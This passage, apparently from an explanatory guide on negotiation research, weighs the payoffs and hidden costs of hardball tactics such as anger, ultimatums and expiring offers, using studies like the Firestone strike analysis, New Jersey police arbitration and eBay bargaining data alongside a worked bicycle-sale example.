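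Even so, the results cast doubt on the concessions in earlier experiments. If some of the phone sellers would have left the angry buyer given the chance, his average gain would have been smaller, and he might have done worse than a neutral buyer. Van Kleef and two colleagues similarly warned in 2010 that researchers who give people no way to leave may wrongly conclude that people tend to cooperate.

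The recruiters rated an angry candidate as more selfish than a neutral one (5.5 versus 4.1 on a seven-point scale), and this difference helped explain why they left. In the backpack sale, people considered anger less appropriate in the first round than in the fifth. Yip and Schweinsberg reason that by the fifth round, a string of poor offers gives the counterpart an excuse to be angry. This agrees with the finding that late threats win more than early ones. But the late group had been unable to leave during the first four rounds, so some of them may have got used to bargaining.

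Walking away is even easier when there is someone else to deal with. Van Beest and colleagues (2008) studied negotiations among more than two parties, where people could exclude an angry negotiator from a profitable deal and make it with someone else.

### Offers that expire

An offer that expires quickly is an ultimatum whose main purpose is to make the other side decide before they know their alternatives. Suppose the bicycle seller has not yet asked the shop for a price, and thinks the shop is equally likely to offer $400 or $440. A buyer offers her $425. If the offer stands for a week, she will ask the shop first and refuse him half the time. If it expires tonight, she has to compare $425 with an average of $420, and a seller who cares only about money will accept. The deadline doubles his chance of getting the bicycle. It costs her $7.50 on average, because with a week to decide she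 could have taken whichever price was higher.

The buyer loses this advantage if the deadline annoys her enough to refuse, and the evidence from research on time pressure is mixed on how likely that is. Among the studies that Schweinsberg and colleagues review, Moore (2004) found that more time pressure led to more impasses, while Stuhlmacher and colleagues (1998) found that it could reduce them. In an experiment by Ghosh (1996), negotiators received each offer either immediately or after a 45-second delay. With the delay, 46% of negotiations ended in an impasse, compared with 14% without it.

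These are all studies of time pressure in general, and everyone in a laboratory can see that the clock is real. With most deadlines outside the laboratory, a seller may suspect that the buyer will extend the deadline. If she lets it pass and he renews the offer, he loses the advantage of the deadline and some of his credibility.

Delay can also help the person under pressure. Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv (2014) found that negotiators delayed on purpose until a new alternative turned up or an existing one improved. A short deadline prevents this, so it should be most useful against people who expect better offers soon, though they also have the most reason to refuse it.

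### Binding yourself in advance

In Schelling's example, a house buyer gains by making it ruinous for himself to pay more than $16,000. Mathematical models support Schelling's reasoning. According to Schweinsberg and colleagues, these models show that committing to a tough position can help when uncertainty is high, but that it also raises the risk of an impasse.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested a different kind of commitment, which bound the proposer to give something away. In half of their sessions, the proposer had to contribute to the shared project regardless of what the responder decided. This commitment lowered the agreement rate from 72% to 36% in the basic version and from 91% to 73% when the players could chat. In the version where they could contribute after a refusal, the rate fell from 55% to 47%, which could have been due to chance.

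The commitment took away the proposer's bargaining power. The responder already had the benefit of the contribution, so he had less to gain from a deal, and the proposer had to pay him to join in. The theory behind the experiment predicted a payment of 5 points, but in the basic version proposers offered less than one on average. Perhaps they were unwilling to give more because they had already given the responder 10 points of benefit.

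In the bicycle sale, this is like a buyer who promises a glowing review whatever the price, and then can't offer it in exchange for a discount. The experiment shows the risk of giving away a bargaining chip, but it provides no evidence on whether people walk out on a negotiator who has bound himself to a tough demand.

### Fearing an impasse too much

Failed deals are a real loss, but negotiators can also try too hard to avoid them. In a survey by O'Connor and Adams (1999), people ranked avoiding an impasse as the second most important sign of a successful negotiation. Mertes and colleagues describe research by Tuncel and colleagues (2016) in which even experienced negotiators often chose a deal that was worth less to them than no deal, because they liked agreement and disliked impasse for their own sake. A bicycle seller makes the same mistake by accepting $390 just to avoid an impasse when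 the shop would have paid $400.

This helps anyone who pressures such people, since they will accept worse terms than their alternatives justify. It also means a negotiator with the same fear will abandon a firm position too early.

People can also overestimate the chance of a breakdown, as first players in the Dufwenberg experiment did when they could receive messages. In the game where grabbing left the second player $3, first players put the chance of punishment at 60% on average. A first player with that belief would expect to earn 0.4 × 17 = $6.80 by grabbing, slightly less than the $7 he could have by sharing. But second players actually punished 43% of the time after a threat, so grabbing was worth about $9.70. A first player who shared for fear of losing everything therefore gave up about $2.70 on average.

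The 43% comes from all versions of the simple game, and the first players who grabbed had chosen to take the risk, perhaps because their partner's threat seemed weak. First players who shared out of fear may therefore have given up less than it appears. Still, the gap between belief and behavior is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of impasse. The buyers in the plant and café experiments by Petrowsky and colleagues may likewise have overestimated how often a high opening would end the talks.

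## Counting retaliation after the agreement

Once the bicycle buyer has paid cash and ridden away, he can do little to get his money back. But suppose the seller also pays a mechanic to overhaul second-hand bicycles before she sells them. If she presses him into accepting a lower price, he can do a worse job. Her gain depends on work he does after they agree, mostly out of her sight.

The payoff test therefore needs another term:

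p(T) × (v(T) − r) − c > p(0) × v(0)

where r is the average value that the other side takes back while carrying out the deal, beyond what it would have withheld anyway. Even a small r can matter. In the earlier example, a high opening that closed 81% of the seller's negotiations raised her average gain by only $1.85. If buyers could take back $2.30 on each completed sale, that improvement would disappear.

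### Conceding openly and retaliating in secret

Wang, Northcraft and Van Kleef's *Beyond negotiated outcomes* (2012) reports two experiments on how people respond to an opponent who shows anger. In the first, where both sides had equal power, people openly conceded to the angry opponent but also covertly sabotaged him, so measuring only the concessions would have made the anger look successful. Feeling mistreated statistically accounted for the link between the opponent's anger and the sabotage.

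Yip and Schweinsberg cite the same research as finding that negotiators are more likely to retaliate covertly when they have less power than their angry counterpart. Weak negotiators also concede the most to anger, according to the pooled estimates described earlier. So anger seems to win the largest concessions from the people most likely to retaliate covertly. A mechanic who gets half his income from the bicycle seller might give in when she gets angry, then fit cheaper brake pads.

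Neither finding shows how much the sabotage cost. In the software sale run by Jang and Bottom, the loss associated with perceived anger amounted to cents.

The other side may also break the deal. *Getting to less* (Hart and Schweitzer, 2020) reviews the few earlier experiments that followed people past the agreement. In two of them, people who had faced an angry counterpart were more likely to abandon a deal they had accepted and take a competing offer. In another, people who had received an offer with a short deadline contributed less in a later game, so an expiring offer can hurt the person who made it even when the recipient accepts.

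### What the angry negotiator gives back

Negotiators who use a hardball tactic can also cause the loss themselves. In *Motivated by guilt and low felt trust* (2019), Campagna, Mislin and Bottom found that negotiators who had expressed anger felt guilty about their aggressive tone and thought the other side trusted them less. They then cooperated more while carrying out the deal, which benefited the other side, even when it cost them money. According to the University of New Hampshire's *In negotiations, hard ball tactics rarely win out in the end*, a summary of Campagna's research, this extra spending wipes out any financial gain from the anger.

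The summary describes some of that spending as a way to keep the deal from going wrong. If the bicycle seller shouts at the mechanic and then buys him better tools, the tools may stop him from skimping. A total that included both the price of the tools and the full damage from an unappeased mechanic would therefore count some of the loss twice. A negotiator who feels no guilt would save the money but might suffer more of the damage.

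### Effort after a contested wage

Hart and Schweitzer measured what people do for a counterpart after settling their pay. Participants played an employee and discussed the wage with an employer, who was really working for the researchers. Half bargained, and the rest learned that they would get 250 of the employer's 500 points. In the bargaining group, the employer usually opened at 150 and raised the offer in steps to 250, so most people in both groups ended up with the same wage.

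The employees then did a tedious task, such as counting the letter "e" in strings of nonsense. In most of the experiments, each correct answer earned the employer 5 points. The employees earned nothing extra and could stop at any time without losing any pay.

| Task | Average output after a fixed wage | Average output after bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 34.2 strings | 24.7 strings |
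| Writing short essays | 132.6 words | 96.4 words |
| Moving sliders | 44.0 sliders | 37.9 sliders |
| Counting letters, with about half of the talks face to face | 26.4 strings | 21.5 strings |
| Counting letters, after talks on three issues | 29.6 strings | 23.9 strings |
| Dragging items into place | 40.7 items | 31.0 items |

People who had bargained did 14% to 28% less work. In the slider and dragging tasks, the raw gap could be due to chance, and it became reliable only after Hart and Schweitzer controlled for factors such as the wage people had expected. But people who had bargained did less all six times.

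The results of the first experiment imply that an employer who bargained ended up about 39 points worse off than one who simply announced a wage of 250. Some employees settled for less than 250, so the average wage after bargaining was about 242 points, a saving of 8. But the employer received 9.5 fewer correct strings, worth 47.5 points. To break even, he would have had to push the wage down to about 202 without the employees reducing their work any further.

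Bargainers saw more conflict with the employer, and this perception accounted for much of the drop in effort. However, they answered the questions about conflict after the work, so some may have reported conflict to excuse working less. Ordinary satisfaction questions would not have revealed the problem. In the experiment with three issues, people who had bargained felt better about the decision process than people with a fixed contract and trusted the employer about as much, yet they worked less.

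These experiments compare bargaining with not bargaining, so they can't show how much a threat adds to the damage. The scripted employer was also rather brusque. In two experiments he opened with "let's get this over with", and Hart and Schweitzer acknowledge that the exchanges may have seemed aggressive. In a supplementary study, friendlier bargaining reduced the harm.

The employees who worked harder had also received an ultimatum, but it offered them half of the money, and they had no reason to expect a negotiation. Hart and Schweitzer warn that "take it or leave it" works differently where people normally haggle. Still, a final offer does not always reduce effort, and a fair one may reduce it less than a series of grudging concessions that leads to the same terms.

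### The Firestone tyres

In early 1994 the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone demanded 12-hour shifts that rotated between day and night, and 30% lower pay for new workers. The union contract expired in April, and 4,200 workers went on strike in July. The company began hiring replacements almost at once. By May 1995 the union's strike fund was empty, and the union offered to return to work unconditionally. The company imposed its last offer, which cut some wages by $5.34 an hour to about $12, and said it would keep the replacements. At that point the company's hard line appeared to have worked.

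Five years later the company recalled 14.4 million tyres, after a series of accidents in which the tread suddenly came off. Regulators linked the tyres under investigation to 271 deaths. In *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, the economists Krueger and Mas (2002) asked whether the dispute had contributed. A code on each tyre identifies its plant and week of manufacture, so they could compare tyres from Decatur, Illinois, where the dispute was most bitter, with tyres from a non-union plant in North Carolina and a Canadian plant with milder labour relations.

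Krueger and Mas calculated how much the failure rate at Decatur differed between 1994–96 and other years, and subtracted the same difference at the other two plants. This *difference-in-differences* method removes the effect of anything that influenced all three plants equally, such as a flaw in the design of the tyre or car. After adjusting for the number of tyres, their age and their type, they found that compensation claims for the tyres Decatur made during the dispute were about 4.4 times as frequent as expected from the comparison. They estimate that the excess defects caused about 35 of the 67 fatal accidents in their records, and about 46 deaths.

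#### What else could explain the defects

The result was at least as strong for replacement tyres, whose distribution Ford didn't control. That makes it less likely that the pattern came from a change in where Ford sent its cars, which could matter because drivers in hot states have more tread failures. In Firestone's own stress tests, which run each tyre on a machine at a fixed load, pressure and temperature until it bursts, the Decatur tyres from the dispute also did worse, lasting about 17 miles less than expected from the comparison.

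Untrained replacement workers are a more serious alternative explanation, but the monthly figures don't fit it well. Complaints were already high for tyres made in the first half of 1994, when the company was demanding concessions but had not yet hired replacements. They were relatively low for tyres made in early 1995, when replacements were building many of them. They peaked for tyres made in late 1995, when returning strikers worked beside the people who had replaced them.

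This is consistent with resentful workers taking less care, but it does not prove that anyone deliberately spoiled a tyre. Long shifts may have exhausted people, and inspectors may have let more bad tyres through. Workers also testified that the company pushed them for volume. Quality Magazine's *Firestone Revisited* reports that the company blamed "certain manufacturing factors" at Decatur but denied that labour strife was one of them. Krueger and Mas warn that they could study this plant only because the scandal made its records public, so it is probably an extreme case.

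Whether workers acted out of resentment matters less to an employer calculating whether a hard line was worthwhile. The company brought in the rotating shifts and the replacements as part of its hard line, so any harm from tired or inexperienced workers would count against that line too. The motive matters for predicting what will happen elsewhere, because a negotiator who uses threats without replacing anybody would face only the resentment.

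Most of the bad tyres also date from a period when there was no agreed contract, so the case shows what people do while working on imposed terms. Tyre failures fell back after the settlement of December 1996, which brought back all the strikers and restored their pension benefits. The company's market value fell from $16.7 billion to $7.5 billion in the four months after it announced the tyre recall, though that fall reflects the whole scandal, not only the part the dispute caused.

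### Police who lost their pay case

The Firestone study follows one dispute, while *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (Mas 2006) covers 383, in 255 New Jersey cities between 1978 and 1996. Police there could not strike. If a union and a city failed to agree on pay, each submitted a final offer, and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two.

This rule makes the outcome close to a natural experiment. The arbitrator picks the offer closer to the award he thinks is right, so each side moves its offer towards the award it expects. The ruling then depends largely on the arbitrator's leanings, which neither side can predict. As the theory implies, cities where the police lost had about the same crime and arrest rates before the ruling as cities where they won. Mas compared the change in each group after the ruling, so lasting differences between cities don't affect his estimates.

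In the months after arbitration, police who had won solved 12% more crimes by arrest per resident than police who had lost. Reported crime rose by 5.5% after losses. People whom the losing officers arrested for serious crimes were also less likely to go to prison and received shorter sentences, even when Mas compared arrests on similar charges. This suggests that the officers helped prosecutors less.

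Where the police lost, the city had offered an average rise of 6.4% and the union had asked for 7.9%. A winning city therefore paid its officers only about 1.4% less than if it had lost, but those officers solved roughly a tenth fewer crimes than officers who had won.

Arrests do not always benefit the public, and Mas treats the arrest figures as an imperfect measure of good policing. The 12% is a difference between winners and losers, so part of it may come from winners working harder. But the losers' performance fell further the more their award fell short of their demand, while the distance between award and demand did not affect the winners' performance.

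The result shows that people do less when they end up below the figure they had in mind, even if the procedure was fair. It doesn't measure retaliation against hardball tactics, because nobody threatened these officers and a third party set their pay. A negotiator who wins a large concession should expect some of this drop in effort even if she asks politely. The police had also made their demand in public, and someone who has never named a figure may feel the loss less, though that can't be tested with Mas's data.

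### When the other side can take value back

The size of r depends on how much the other side still has to do and how much of that the negotiator can check or enforce. George Mason University's *How Negotiators Should Decide Whether to Play Nice or Rough* (2022) describes later experiments by Hart and Schweitzer that separate settings where a damaged relationship reduces the final payoff from settings where it hardly matters. In one experiment, participants played a boss negotiating pay with a new sales employee who, like the mechanic, still had to do the real work.

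In a cash sale r is close to zero, because the exchange is over at once. It is also small when the remaining duties are simple and enforceable in court, such as paying a fixed sum on a fixed date. Sales of goods are often riskier than they look, because the seller may still choose which item to send, when to deliver it and how carefully to pack it.

Services are the hard case, and Hart and Schweitzer say they make up more than two-thirds of the world economy. About half of the recent negotiation studies they surveyed involved a service. Even in studies set in a service or employment context, none of the researchers they cite considered how the bargaining might affect the work.

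Tyre making shows why inspection gives only partial protection. A tyre can have more than 26 components and take 29 steps to make, and Decatur's workers had a lot of discretion over how carefully they wrapped the steel belts. By 2000, one in 400 of the tyres the plant made in 1995 had come back under warranty with a separated tread, so such failures were rare and took years to appear. Every Firestone tyre in the stress tests passed the industry's speed standard, including those made during the dispute, which burst sooner, so a contract that demanded that standard would not have protected the buyer.

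#### The price of an overhaul

In an invented example, a good overhaul adds $100 to the value of one of the seller's bicycles and the mechanic charges $60, so she gains $40. She threatens to take her business to another workshop, and he lowers his price to $52. If he works as well as before, she now gains $48. If the overhaul is 8% worse, it adds only $92 and she gains $40, the same as without the threat. If he does 19% less, as the letter counters did after bargaining over three issues, it adds $81 and she gains $29, which is $11 less than without the threat.

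Now suppose she can check the brakes and gears on a test ride before she pays, and these account for half the value. He can then skimp only on the remaining $50 worth, such as the bearings, which will not fail until spring. A 19% drop there costs her $9.50, so she still loses money by making the threat. If she could check three-quarters of the value, the drop would cost her $4.75, and she would be $3.25 better off for having made the threat.

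The laboratory figure probably overstates how much a mechanic would retaliate. Unlike a student counting letters, he can take pride in his work and has other customers to think about. Hart and Schweitzer expect the effect to be weaker when people gain something from doing the work well. By the same reasoning, a customer could reduce the risk by paying part of the price only if the bicycle is still running well in three months.

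In *After the deal* (2011), Mislin, Campagna and Bottom tested a similar arrangement in two experiments on an employment contract. In the first, people carried out the agreement more vigorously when the contract offered enough pay that depended on results, and also when the two sides had built trust by talking. A negotiator who uses pressure damages that trust, so she has to rely more on the contract. If the mechanic demands an extra $8 from her to accept a three-month guarantee, she is paying the full price again.

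## Counting the cost to reputation and later dealings

A mechanic who resents the bicycle seller can do worse work on the bicycle in front of him. He can also bargain harder over the next one, refuse to work for her again, or warn other mechanics about her. To cover later dealings, the payoff test needs two more terms:

p(T) × (v(T) − r) − c − n × d − m × s × e > p(0) × v(0)

Here n is the number of later dealings with the same person, and d is what she loses in each one because of the tactic. She will also deal m times with other people, a share s of whom have heard about her, and e is what she loses in each dealing with someone who has. Both d and e can be negative, because someone who thinks she is tough may ask her for less.

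Researchers have measured very little of what hardball tactics do to a negotiator's reputation and later dealings. Van Kleef and De Dreu, who published an experiment on repeated negotiations in 2010, noted that earlier work on anger covered only single encounters. In the pooled research on opening offers, at most 17 of the 374 effects come from people who dealt with each other more than once.

### The same person next time

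The students in that experiment had sold phones to either an angry or a neutral buyer. When they met the same buyer again to negotiate over computer parts, they asked the angry one for an average of 32.1 points out of a possible 50, compared with 38.3 for the neutral one. Their estimates of the buyer's limits statistically accounted for the whole difference, so they had apparently decided that the angry buyer was tough. When students believed the buyer was new, they asked for about 36 points.

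This makes d negative. The angry buyer kept a six-point advantage over the neutral one, or four points over a stranger. But the buyer was a computer program, and these figures are demands, not agreed terms.

Losing money to someone seems to have the opposite effect. Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange*, told participants that another person would divide $5 between the two of them. In fact, a program divided the money and gave the participant either $2.60 or a few cents. Participants then negotiated a job contract with someone they thought was either the same person or a new one.

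In the first experiment, 82 students played the recruiter and stated only their opening demand, out of a possible 5,200 points. They asked for 4,564 points after a greedy split and 4,034 after a generous one when they faced the same person. They did not ask for more after a greedy split when they faced someone new.

The second experiment used live pairs, 70 of which produced usable data. Only the job candidate had been through the $5 split, and the recruiter didn't know about it. After reaching an agreement, the candidate could break it for a rival contract worth 200 points more, which would leave the recruiter with only 3,000 points. The table shows the results for candidates who believed the recruiter had divided the $5.

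| | After a generous split | After a greedy split |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's opening demand | 8,753 | 10,900 |
| Joint value of the deal | 15,011 | 13,612 |
| Candidates who broke the deal | 9 of 19 | 11 of 15 |
| Joint value after any broken deals | 12,321 | 10,600 |
| Candidate's lead over the recruiter | 1,279 | 2,918 |

We can work out from the last two rows that candidates ended up with about 6,800 points whether the split was generous or greedy. Recruiters got about 5,500 after a generous split and 3,800 after a greedy one. So candidates who felt cheated hurt the recruiter without gaining or losing much themselves.

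With 1,000 points worth $1, the greedy split cost the recruiter about $1.70 in the later negotiation. A real person who gave away five cents instead of $2.60 would have kept an extra $2.55, so they would still be ahead after one later negotiation with that loss, but behind after two.

The groups were small, and Mislin and colleagues often used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a predicted difference to reach statistical significance. The difference in broken deals could easily be due to chance. The researchers also compared a greedy split with a slightly generous one, so greed may do less harm relative to ordinary behavior than their results suggest.

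#### Why the two results differ

The phone sellers had lost nothing to the angry buyer, because the experimenters interrupted the talks before a deal, and his anger gave them a clue about how far he would go. The person who kept almost all of the $5 had taken money that participants felt they should have shared, and they could learn little from the split about his limits in a job negotiation. A bicycle buyer may therefore avoid pushing a seller who held firm last time but try to get even with one who cheated him. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this, but it would explain why the same tactic can help or hurt later.

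In Van Kleef and De Dreu's second experiment, people thought better of a counterpart who apologised for his anger and were more willing to deal with him again. After the apology, people who generally cared about both sides' results bargained more cooperatively, but those who cared mainly about their own bargained more competitively. A selfish buyer may take a seller's apology for shouting as a sign that he can push her further.

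### How people feel afterwards

Ambitious openings and anger both tend to lower the other side's subjective value, meaning how they feel about the negotiation, and this also predicts how the next negotiation goes. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, had people negotiate in two rounds. Those who felt better after the first round earned more in the second, individually and as a pair, even after controlling for first-round earnings. They were also more willing to deal with the same counterpart again, while first-round earnings had no effect on that willingness.

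This doesn't show that good feelings caused the better results. Some people may be pleasant and skilled, and so enjoy both rounds and do well in them.

The person who felt bad did worse in the second round, so the finding also doesn't directly show that hardball tactics hurt the person who uses them. A seller who upsets a buyer might get a better price from him next time, just as the angry buyer faced lower demands. She loses out if he doesn't come back, or if they find fewer trades, since the pair's total also falls. The risk of losing him matters much more when they bargain over price alone.

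Her own feelings may affect her next negotiation as well. MIT News reports that Curhan usually found that good feelings about one deal carried over into the next, but that they sometimes damaged it. *The Dark Side of Subjective Value in Sequential Negotiations* (Becker and Curhan, 2018) traces this damage to pride and anger. According to MIT Sloan, the work concerns people who negotiate with one partner after another, such as sales representatives. A seller who is proud of beating one buyer may therefore bargain worse with the next, even if the new buyer has never heard of her.

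### Strangers who have heard of the negotiator

Experimenters have to separate a reputation from the behavior that earned it to find out what the reputation does by itself. Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002) did this in *Tough guys finish last* by inventing one. They randomly paired relative novices with more experienced negotiators to bargain by email, and told half of the novices that their counterpart was an expert in distributive negotiation.

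Novices who had heard that their experienced counterpart had a reputation for hardball tactics judged that person's intentions more harshly. They used more tactics for claiming value and fewer for finding trades, and the pairs created less value together. Experienced negotiators normally got more out of the deal than novices did, but those with this reputation lost that advantage.

In the bicycle sale, suppose the buyer would pay $25 for the lights, and the seller values them at $5. If he tells her so, she can include them for $15, and each gains $10. If he has heard that she pushes for every dollar, he may not mention the lights, since she might ask for $24. She then misses a $10 gain because of a reputation she may not know she has.

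Later research by Andrea Kupfer Schneider, Catherine Tinsley and Jack Cambria, which INSEAD Knowledge summarises, found the same pattern in sales negotiations over several issues. When negotiators believed that their counterpart was competitive, they shared less about their priorities and reached worse deals than pairs who knew nothing about each other. When they believed that their counterpart was cooperative, they shared more and did better than the uninformed pairs. Only one side needed a cooperative reputation for this to happen, and the other side did not take advantage of it.

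More than 700 lawyers in Chicago and Milwaukee also rated other lawyers they had dealt with, who were then sorted into four groups based on the ratings. The raters considered 72% of the "true problem-solving" lawyers effective and 75% of the "unethical adversarial" ones ineffective. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the same person judged both a lawyer's manners and their effectiveness. Somebody who has lost to an unpleasant opponent may be reluctant to call them good at their job, and the ratings don't show how much either lawyer won for a client.

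All of these laboratory tasks allowed trades between issues, and the harm came from information that the other side withheld. If the bicycle seller has only a price to settle, the other side has much less useful information to withhold. A distributive reputation should do less damage there, and it might even help her.

### How closely a reputation follows behavior

A tactic damages a negotiator's reputation only if people notice it, remember it and tell others. Anderson and Shirako (2007), in *The Origins of Reputation*, followed MBA students through negotiation courses to see how often this happens. In the first study, 80 students each negotiated with four classmates over four weeks and rated how cooperative each had been. At the end they named the classmates they found most trustworthy, found most sympathetic and most wanted on their side.

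Students whose counterparts had rated them as more cooperative got more nominations, but the correlation was only 0.29, so behavior explained about 8% of the differences in reputation. No single week's behavior reliably predicted a student's reputation, although INSEAD Knowledge warns that one strong power move may erase years of work on a collaborative image.

Surprisingly, the share of the value that students won for themselves was unrelated to their reputation (a correlation of −0.04), although the teachers had written every result on a whiteboard. Counterparts did not rate students who won more from them as less cooperative. Classmates seem to have judged people by how they treated others rather than by how much they won. If this holds elsewhere, a seller who politely holds out for $480 would risk her reputation less than one who gets $460 by shouting.

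Hearsay seems to matter more for bad behavior than for good. In a third study, with 39 students, Anderson and Shirako also asked who was ruthless, aggressive or likely to stretch ethical boundaries, and they counted nominations based on direct experience separately from those based on hearsay. A student rated one point less cooperative, on a seven-point scale, got about 1.8 more of these negative nominations from people who had negotiated with them and 1.6 more from people who had only heard about them. A student rated one point more cooperative got only about 0.4 more positive nominations by hearsay, which could be due to chance. With so few students, the exact numbers are unreliable, but the pattern is plausible because people have an obvious reason to warn their friends about a ruthless negotiator.

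The effect also depended heavily on how well known the student was. On the first day of the course, everyone rated how well they knew each classmate. Well-known students got a bad reputation if they behaved selfishly and a good one if they behaved cooperatively. Little-known students' behavior hardly affected their reputation.

Students in an MBA class know one another and talk about negotiation every week, but many real negotiations give other people much less to talk about. Welsh, in *The Reputational Advantages of Demonstrating Trustworthiness*, describes legal negotiation as "largely nontransparent" and asks how lawyers could even know their own reputations. A private seller who threatens one buyer in her garage may therefore not hurt her reputation at all, while a well-known dealer who does the same may hurt theirs a lot.

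### When a name for toughness pays

A reputation for toughness has mostly been a disadvantage so far, but it can also deter people from making demands, for the same reason that Schelling thought an insurance company could threaten lawsuits more convincingly than a private driver. Economists study this with models in which some bargainers never give in and ordinary ones may pretend to be just as stubborn.

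Suppose the bicycle seller insists on $480 and the buyer on $420. If one gives in, that person gains $20 over having no deal and the other gains $80. Waiting costs each of them $3 a day, so holding out another day for the extra $60 is worthwhile only if the other side has at least a 5% chance of giving in that day (0.05 × $60 = $3). In the model, ordinary bargainers give in just often enough to keep the other side waiting.

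Each day that passes without a concession makes it more likely that the other side is truly stubborn. If the buyer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the seller is stubborn, then after t days he puts it at

0.20 / 0.95^t

which reaches 100% after about 31 days. If she starts out with a 10% suspicion about him, she needs about 45 days to become certain. But an ordinary buyer has no reason to hold out once he is sure that she will never move, so he would give in on day 31. An ordinary seller would foresee this and wait for it, which leaves him no reason to hold out on day 30, or on any day before that.

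The buyer's weaker reputation therefore has to matter at the start, so in the model half of all buyers give in immediately. The stubborn 10% then make up 20% of the buyers who are left, which matches the seller's reputation, and the two sides can wait on equal terms. An ordinary seller wins $80 half of the time and otherwise expects no more than the $20 she would get by giving in, so she averages $50.

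| Chance that she is stubborn | Chance that he is stubborn | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | $20 |
| 20% | 10% | $50 |
| 50% | 5% | $74 |
| 20% | 0% | $80 |

So a reputation for toughness helps only if it is stronger than the other side's. Two people with equal reputations gain just $20 each, instead of the $50 each they would get by splitting the difference, because they lose the rest by waiting. In the second row, she is twice as likely as he is to be stubborn, but she still does no better than if she had settled at $450 straight away. Her reputation would help her against people who have none, such as private buyers who rarely haggle, but not against a dealer who is as tough as she is.

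The model leaves out many of the ways pressure can hurt the person who uses it. Nobody in it gets angry, buys a different bicycle out of spite or retaliates after the sale, and the two sides negotiate only over price. It also assumes that both sides know each other's reputations, which the MBA studies suggest is often untrue. Van Kleef and De Dreu's experiment supports the model's central idea, since students asked for less from someone they thought was tough. But the students could not leave the negotiation or gain a reputation of their own.

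### What decides between the two

Suppose a seller uses a threat to get an extra $8 for a bicycle from a courier firm that buys one from her every month. If the firm's buyer retaliates by bargaining $2 off each later price, four more sales cancel the extra $8. If he decides that she is tough and demands less, so that each later price is $2 higher, four more sales double it. More sales make either effect larger, but they don't determine which one occurs.

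That depends more on whether he can go elsewhere. The next 12 sales are worth $600 to her, so even a 2% chance of losing the firm's business costs her $12 on average, which is more than the threat won. Curhan and colleagues found that feelings, not earnings, predict the wish to deal again, which suggests that she shouldn't count on good prices to keep him. If she is the only seller in town, he has to come back, and she may benefit from being known as tough. But the job candidates who felt cheated and the tyre workers at Decatur still found ways to hurt people they had to deal with.

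The faster word spreads, the more a seller's reputation affects her sales to strangers. If she gains $8 per sale by threatening every new buyer, she loses money overall when the share of buyers who know her reputation, multiplied by her average loss with each of them, exceeds $8. If one buyer in 20 has heard about her, she would have to lose $160 with each of those buyers to cancel the gain, which is impossible when a whole sale is worth $50 to her. If every buyer reads reviews of her first, a loss of $8 with each cancels it.

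The lawyers' ratings fit this reasoning. Schneider, Tinsley and Cambria expected reputations to form more easily in a smaller community, and a larger share of cooperative lawyers were rated effective in Milwaukee than in Chicago. Wide publicity would also help a seller who wants to be known for never backing down. It is most likely to help her when price is the only issue and her buyers have no other seller. If they can buy elsewhere, or if she needs them to tell her what they want, the same publicity will probably cost her money.

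## Checking laboratory estimates against real markets and disputes

Real buyers, sellers and debtors use pressure when their own money is at stake, so records of their dealings can show whether the laboratory estimates hold outside the lab. But these people chose their own tactics, so simply counting successes can give a badly wrong estimate of how well a tactic works.

### Why a raw success rate misleads

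Suppose 200 people in a town are selling bicycles. A hundred of them have a good offer from another buyer and get $470 whether or not they give an ultimatum. The other hundred get $440 either way. If 80 sellers in the first group and 20 in the second give ultimatums, those who give them average $464 and the rest average $446. The $18 gap looks like the gain from giving an ultimatum, although no ultimatum changed a price.

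The error can also make threats look more harmful than they are. People often threaten someone who has already cheated them, and those disputes might have gone unsettled even if they had written politely.

Successful threats also leave little evidence. Suppose 100 buyers threaten to post a bad review and 70 sellers give in. If buyers carry out their threats after 43% of the refusals, as second players did in the Dufwenberg experiment, they post about 13 reviews. A researcher who collected the reviews would find 13 failed threats and no successful ones, even though 70% of the threats worked.

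The best check is to assign the tactic at random in a real market. Researchers can also look for an outside event that changed what some people could do, as Mas did with arbitrators' rulings in police pay disputes. Otherwise they have to compare people who are similar in the ways they can measure, and hope that the differences they can't measure don't matter much.

### Haggling on eBay

On eBay's Best Offer platform, a seller posts a price, a buyer can propose a lower one, and the two can then trade counteroffers. Backus, Blake and colleagues examined this bargaining in over 25 million listings in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2020). A third of the interactions ended in immediate agreement, and the rest ended in a delayed agreement or none. NBER's summary of the research, *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* (2020), puts agreement after the buyer's first offer at only 17%. The two figures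 may count interactions differently, since one listing can attract several buyers.

By the earlier calculation, a high opening loses money for a seller who normally closes only half of her negotiations, which is about the rate on eBay. But that calculation treats every failed negotiation as a lost sale, and an eBay seller can often wait for the next buyer, so a failure may only delay her sale. If each delay costs her $5, then with an ordinary opening she sells at $450 after one failure on average, and ends up with $445. With the high opening, which cuts her share of deals to 32%, she sells at $458 after about 2.1 failures, and ends up with a little over $447. The high opening is therefore more profitable as long as each failure costs her less than about $7. To decide whether to be tough, she needs to know how soon another buyer will turn up as well as how often negotiations break down.

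Many failed negotiations on eBay probably don't prevent a deal that both sides wanted. For example, a buyer may offer $100 for a $500 bicycle in case the seller is careless, and the seller's refusal adds to the breakdown rate.

#### Splitting the difference

Bargainers on eBay tend to propose a price halfway between the two most recent offers. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, found the same habit in seven settings: used cars, insurance claims for injuries, a TV game show, auto rickshaw rides, housing, online retail and international trade tariffs.

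The habit of splitting the difference would help explain why high openings raise the price. If the bicycle seller asks $500 and the buyer offers $400, the midpoint is $450. If she had asked $530 and the buyer had still offered $400, the midpoint would have been $465, so half of any increase in her opening goes into the price. The buyer can lower the price in the same way by starting lower.

The habit also rewards people who don't take the first midpoint. Suppose the seller proposes $450 and the buyer, instead of accepting, splits the difference again between his $400 and her $450. He offers $425, she answers with $437.50, and if they carry on in this way, the price settles at

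(S + 2B) / 3

where S is her asking price and B is his first offer. With $500 and $400 that comes to about $433, or $17 less than the first midpoint. The buyer's opening counts twice as much as the seller's because she was the first to split. A seller who expects this should therefore hold back from proposing the midpoint, or say that it is her last word. But a buyer who answers a fair-looking proposal with another cut may annoy her enough to lose the bicycle.

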